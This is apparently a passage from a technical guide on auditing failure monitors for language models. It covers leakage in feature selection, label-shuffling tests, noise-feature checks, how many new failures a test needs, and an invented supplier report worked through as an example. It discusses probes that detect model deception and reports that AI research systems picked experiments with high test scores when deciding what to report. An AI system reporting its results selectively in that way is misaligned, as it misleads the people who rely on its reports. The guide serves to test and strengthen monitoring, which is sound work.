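$$\text{reported} - \text{new} = (\text{reported} - \text{clean}) + (\text{clean} - \text{new}).$$

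The "clean" score is measured without leakage on data like the training data, and the "new" score is measured on data from elsewhere. Leakage accounts for the difference between the score with leakage and the clean score. Nested cross-validation can remove this difference, but not the difference between the clean and new scores.

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored much lower on data that differed from their training data. Three of the five reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts, but the best score on the two new datasets combined was 0.722. Leakage is an unlikely explanation because the layer and weights came from training data alone. The best probe scored 0.992 on 54 new examples in which, as in training, only the opening instruction made a reply deceptive. On 742 role-playing examples, where honest and deceptive replies had different wording, the best score was 0.706.

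Cho and colleagues saw a similar failure, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66, when they trained on one set of questions and tested on another. A better split could not have fixed this problem, but more varied training data, drawn from several datasets, raised the AUROCs to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters.

The mix of examples can also lower a score. The AUROC of Hai and Li's probes fell from 1.000 to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% of sentences contained a marked word and the rest had random labels. No probe could have done much better, because neither sentence is marked in 0.7², or 49%, of pairs, and a probe can only guess how to rank those. Guessing gets half of them right, so the highest possible AUROC is 1 − 0.49/2, or 0.755.

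A probe may also rely more on the prompt than on the model's response to it. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that had produced none of the responses, and the probe still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72. Much of the signal was therefore available from the prompt alone. That part of the signal would be useful in deployment only while similar prompts kept causing the same behaviour.

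Staged failures involve a trade-off between the two kinds of error. Bajwa and Poesio could create hundreds of deceptive examples because an instruction supplied the label, and with so many positives, luck has little influence on the choice of layer. But staged deception may differ from deception that arises in ordinary use. The operator has real failures, but only ten. The operator could choose the layer, features and weights on staged failures, set the threshold on ordinary negatives, and score the finished probe once on the ten real failures. The estimate would still be imprecise, but no choice would have depended on the failures used to calculate it.

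## Checking a reported detection rate for leakage

Someone who reads that a monitor detects 95% of failures did not choose its features or make its folds, so how far they can check the claim depends on what the researchers released. That may be only a written report, or it may also include the code, the data, or the monitor itself, which the reader can test on new failures.

Leakage is hard to detect from a paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that can carry out research from the first idea to the finished paper. They had a language model judge whether the systems' work contained any of four faults, including data leakage. The model was 51% accurate, close to guessing, when it saw only the papers, and 74% accurate when it also had the logs and code. Neither system trained on test data, but both favoured experiments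 with high test scores when deciding what to report, and a finished paper does not show the discarded experiments. Papers by people may be easier or harder to judge, but they can omit the same information.

### Questions for the text

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How many positives were there, and from how many groups? | Both counts | Only the total number of runs |
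| How many candidate features did the researchers start with? | The number before any filter | Only the number they kept |
| Which labels did they use to choose features? | Those of each round's training part | "We first identified the most predictive features" |
| How often did they score the test data? | Once, with everything fixed | The best of several layers, thresholds or random seeds |

A reader can also quickly check a reported detection rate against the number of positives. With 12 failures, a single run of cross-validation can give a detection rate of 92% or 100%, but not 95%. A reported 95% must be an average over repetitions, or the researchers must have counted artificial positives.

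For the third question, *Structural neuroimaging as clinical predictor* (2018) gives a rule of thumb that analysts should use a test case's label only to score its prediction. Choosing the best of several test scores also breaks this rule. Sasse and colleagues mention a machine learning competition in which a team was disqualified and its paper withdrawn because of repeated scoring on the test set. Choosing the best random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, can also raise the score. When Roth reported the best of ten seeds, the AUROC rose by 0.045 on average, though the effect vanished in datasets of about 5,000 rows.

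A reader who knows the counts can work out what useless features would have scored after full-data selection. The apparent separation, given earlier as $\delta = \sqrt{m}\,\bar z\sqrt{1/n_1+1/n_0}$, depends only on the number of features kept, the numbers of positives and negatives, and $\bar z$. The value of $\bar z$ is about 2.1 if the researchers kept one candidate in 10, 2.9 for one in 100, 3.6 for one in 1,000 and 4.1 for one in 10,000. Useless features would then score an AUROC of $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt2)$, so a reported AUROC no higher than that is no evidence of a working monitor unless the researchers selected features inside the folds. This benchmark is usually too high for correlated features.

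A score far above earlier results is also a reason to suspect leakage. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Earlier studies had found this hard, and the paper's result was due to leakage.

### Finding the selection call in the code

With the code in hand, the reader looks for every function that receives labels and checks whether it runs before or after the split. In Python, four typical lines look like this:

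```
selector.fit(X, y)                        leak, if the split comes later
selector.fit(X[train], y[train])          correct
cross_val_score(selector_and_model, X, y) correct: refits both in each round
features = load("top20.csv")              unknown: who made this list, and how?
```

The third line receives all the labels but is still correct if the feature selector is part of the object that the function refits. The fourth is the hardest to judge because the selection happened in another script or by hand.

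*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example of the first line. Its script selects the best 25 of 10,000 random features before splitting the data and reports an accuracy of 0.76 on random labels.

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that finds leakage without running the code. It follows each dataset through the script and marks operations that combine information from several rows, such as averaging a column or ranking features. It issues a warning if the result of such an operation on test rows reaches the training data. The team checked 100 notebooks (files that mix code and text) by hand and could run the detector on 94 of them. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 real problems. Some misses involved unsupported software libraries or models saved in external files.

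The detector flagged 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. That figure is weak evidence about feature selection, because the most common preprocessing faults were steps that don't use labels, such as rescaling. The detector's rules also treat data scored inside a loop as reused, so a correct, hand-written cross-validation could trigger a warning about repeated testing. It cannot detect a feature that stands in for the label, related examples on both sides of a split, or a test set that the analyst reused across versions of a notebook.

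*LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts this detector into a popular code editor and adds automatic repairs. The paper relies on accuracy figures from Yang and colleagues instead of new measurements, and it warns that users may need to check the repairs. One repair for repeated testing inserts a command to load new test data, but the user still has to find that data. In the paper's example, the repaired script prepares the new data correctly but then uses the unprepared version for scoring.

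*bioLeak* examines fitted models instead of code. Its audit looks for near-duplicate examples, for folds that coincide with batches or studies, and for single features that nearly reproduce the label. The last check rescales each feature's AUROC so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and flags scores of 0.9 or more. It caught a slightly noisy copy of the label in all 50 simulated datasets. In a study of ovarian cancer, it missed a noisier copy that scored only 0.54, though a joint test of all the features gave a p-value of 0.0099. It would also miss features selected because of a chance association with the label. An average feature of this kind in the operator's log would score about 0.52.

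The simulations in *bioLeak* did not include full-data selection. The package can select features correctly inside each fold, but if an analyst gives it a table that already contains only the 20 best features, it has no record of the other 4,076.

### The label-shuffling test

A reader with the data and a working copy of the procedure can test the whole of it at once. Shuffling the labels at random removes any real relation between features and failures, so an honest procedure should then score about 0.5. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, sets out a version that covers every step:

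1. Run the procedure on the original labels and record the score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels among the runs. If all the runs from one source share a label, as one patient's recordings do, shuffle the labels among sources.
3. Discard everything computed with the old labels, including the feature list, settings, threshold and stratified folds.
4. Repeat the researchers' procedure exactly, with any selection they made before the split, and record the score $T_b$.
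5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say $B = 200$ times.

The average of the shuffled scores reveals leakage. If it is 0.9, the procedure produces an AUROC of 0.9 from labels that mean nothing. The same scores also give a p-value for the original result:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

As in Jalal-Kamali's test, 200 shuffles cannot give a value below 1/201, or about 0.005, however good the monitor is.

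Step 3 is where analysts go wrong. Suppose the operator's 4,096 features are all useless, and full-data selection with ten failures gives an AUROC of 0.999. The outcome of the test depends on what the operator repeats after each shuffle:

| Repeated after each shuffle | Typical AUROC on shuffled labels | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, training and scoring | 0.999 | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Training and scoring | 0.5 | 0.005 |
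| Nothing; shuffled labels compared with stored scores | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The operator picked the 20 features because they matched the original labels, but they don't match shuffled labels in the same way. If the test keeps those features, the scores on shuffled labels return to 0.5, and the procedure appears free of leakage. The original score is then higher than all 200 shuffled scores, so a worthless monitor's result looks highly significant. If the operator repeats the selection for each set of shuffled labels, each set gets its own 20 features that match it by chance, and the original 0.999 is no longer unusual.

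Alve measured a milder form of this error in simulated data with no real effect, where an analyst compared eight candidate models for 40 participants. At a nominal 5% level, repeating the whole comparison after each shuffle gave a false positive rate of 4%, while keeping the winning model fixed gave 24%. These rates appear to be one and six of 25 simulated datasets, so the true rates are uncertain, but the difference is in the expected direction. The average shuffled AUROC was 0.557 with the comparison repeated and 0.479 without it, so only repeating the comparison showed that the search itself raised the score.

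Published advice on checking for leakage does not always say to repeat feature selection. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, recommends shuffling the training labels and retraining the model if a score seems too high. This can expose some errors, but it misses the leak that occurs when an analyst ranks the features before the split. The retrained model still uses the features selected with the original labels and learns arbitrary weights for them, so its score averages about 0.5, as it would without a leak.

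By default, the audit in *bioLeak* retrains the model each time it shuffles the labels, but it also has a much faster version that compares the shuffled labels with stored scores. In simulations with real signal and no leak, the fast version gave a significant result 84% of the time. A significant result from this version shows that scores and labels are related, which is as true of a good monitor as of a leaky one.

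Even the full test can miss leakage. If a log field is filled in only after a crash, shuffling breaks its link with the label, and the shuffled scores look normal. Alve notes that the test also cannot account for choices researchers made earlier after seeing results on the same data. With few positives, a large p-value is weak evidence that a classifier is useless. For 38 students, seven of them with depression, Alve obtained an AUROC of 0.636 and a p-value of 0.17, which is consistent with either a useless classifier or a modestly useful one.

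The computation is often manageable. For 200 shuffles, a fixed rule with five folds needs 1,000 fits, while the nested procedure, at 245 fits per shuffle, needs 49,000. Far fewer shuffles are enough to detect a large leak. In the operator's log, AUROCs from single shuffles vary by about 0.1, so the average of 20 is accurate to within a few hundredths.

### Noise features and a corrected rerun

A second test for leakage is to add random columns to the candidate features, rerun the procedure, and see whether the score rises. For example, in a log with 100 failures among 10,000 runs and 4,096 useless features, selecting features on the full data gives an apparent AUROC of 0.84. Adding nine random columns for every original one raises it to about 0.88, although the new columns contain no information. With fold-internal selection, the AUROC stays near 0.5. When some of the original features are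 useful, adding random columns tends to lower a leak-free score.

The reader can also count how many random columns the procedure selects. If the reader adds as many random columns as there are original features, and ten of the 20 selected columns are random, the ranking does no better than chance. If 20 original features truly differ between failures and negatives by half a standard deviation, about one of the selected columns would be random with 100 failures, but about nine would be with ten failures. This count measures the quality of the ranking, which can be poor even without a leak.

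The most direct check is to move the selection inside the folds, as in the corrected script earlier, and compare the new score with the original on identical folds. *bioLeak* automates this comparison and recommends at least 20 repetitions with new folds. In its ovarian cancer example, with deliberately leaky features, the AUROC fell from 0.791 to 0.611. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.172 to 0.186, is narrow because every repetition used the same 2,015 samples.

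### How many new failures are enough

A reader can check a reported detection rate on new failures without the code or training data. The supplier first freezes the monitor and its threshold. Someone who hasn't seen the alarms then labels every new run, because labelling only the flagged runs would leave out the failures the monitor missed.

Suppose the claim is a detection rate of 95%, and the reader suspects 60%. With 14 new failures, the reader can accept the claim if the monitor misses at most two. A monitor with detection rate $d$ passes with probability

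$$\sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{14}{j} (1-d)^j\, d^{\,14-j}.$$

For $d = 0.95$, the three terms are 0.488, 0.359 and 0.123, which add up to 97%. For $d = 0.60$, they are 0.001, 0.007 and 0.032, or 4% in total.

| New failures | Misses allowed | 95% monitor passes | 60% monitor passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 5% |
| 14 | 2 | 97% | 4% |

Fourteen failures is the smallest number that keeps both kinds of mistake below 5%. The calculation assumes the failures are independent, so 14 failures from one prompt template would not be enough. If one run in 100 fails, collecting 14 failures takes about 1,400 labelled runs, and if one in 1,000 fails, it takes about 14,000. Distinguishing a detection rate of 95% from one of 85% with the same reliability takes roughly 90 failures.

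If a monitor fails this test, its evaluation may have been leaky, or the new runs may differ from the old ones. The shuffling test can help tell these explanations apart.

### Reporting standards

Several reporting standards cover the information needed for these checks. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheets require an argument that the test data stayed separate throughout preprocessing, modelling and evaluation, including during feature selection. REFORMS, a 32-item checklist, likewise calls for a justification that preprocessing and modelling used only training data. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for clinical prediction models, calls for a description of all model-building steps, so a study with leakage can still meet this requirement if it describes those steps accurately.

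There is little evidence that the standards reduce leakage, and AI Snake Oil calls a checklist "far from enough". According to Princeton University's website, info sheets would have exposed the errors in all four faulty civil war papers, but Kapoor and Narayanan already knew of those errors. The website also says that a sheet cannot stop false claims, and that outsiders can verify a sheet only if they can reproduce the analysis.

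Reviews of TRIPOD+AI mostly measure whether papers include the items on its checklist. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that machine-learning studies reported 28% of these items on average, though many of the studies probably predate the guideline. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* found 60% in another field. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* cites a comparison of abstracts from two 18-month periods, in which confidence intervals were rare and did not become more common.

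A study can also get a high overall rating for its reporting and still omit details needed to check for leakage. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* rated the reporting of 41 of 75 sepsis studies as good, but found that the studies described feature engineering, tuning and code availability inconsistently.

### Auditing an invented report

Imagine that a supplier of a failure monitor for a language model reports the following:

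> The monitor detects 95% of failures at a 1% false alarm rate (AUROC 0.99). We analysed 2,000 runs, including 20 failures. We identified the 20 internal features most associated with failure and evaluated a logistic regression by stratified five-fold cross-validation. A permutation test with 200 shuffles confirmed the result (p = 0.005).

The detection rate is arithmetically possible, since it corresponds to 19 of 20 failures. The report omits the number of candidate features and the sources of the failures. When asked, the supplier says there were 16,384 candidates and each failure came from a different prompt template. Keeping 20 of 16,384 features gives a $\bar z$ of 3.5 and a $\delta$ of 3.52. Even useless, independent features would reach an AUROC of 0.99 and a detection rate of 88% if they were selected on the full data. The order of the sentences in the report suggests that the supplier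 did select features before cross-validation. The p-value is the smallest possible with 200 shuffles, and the report omits which steps the supplier repeated for each shuffle.

The script ranks the features on line 12, before it creates the folds on line 18. The shuffling loop starts on line 30 and reuses the ranked list, so the permutation test could not have detected the leak.

The reader shuffles the labels 20 times, rerunning the script from line 12 each time, and gets an average AUROC of 0.97. With the original labels and the ranking moved inside the folds, the monitor detects 12 of the 20 failures at the same false alarm rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is 36% to 81%.

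To test the claim on new failures, the supplier fixes the monitor and its threshold, and the reader then collects 1,400 new runs, of which 14 fail. The monitor catches nine of the failures and raises 14 false alarms. If its true detection rate were 95%, it would miss five or more of 14 failures less than once in 2,000 such tests, so the reader rejects the claim. The supplier can instead report that the monitor detected nine of 14 new failures (64%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 87%) and that nine of its 23 alarms were real.
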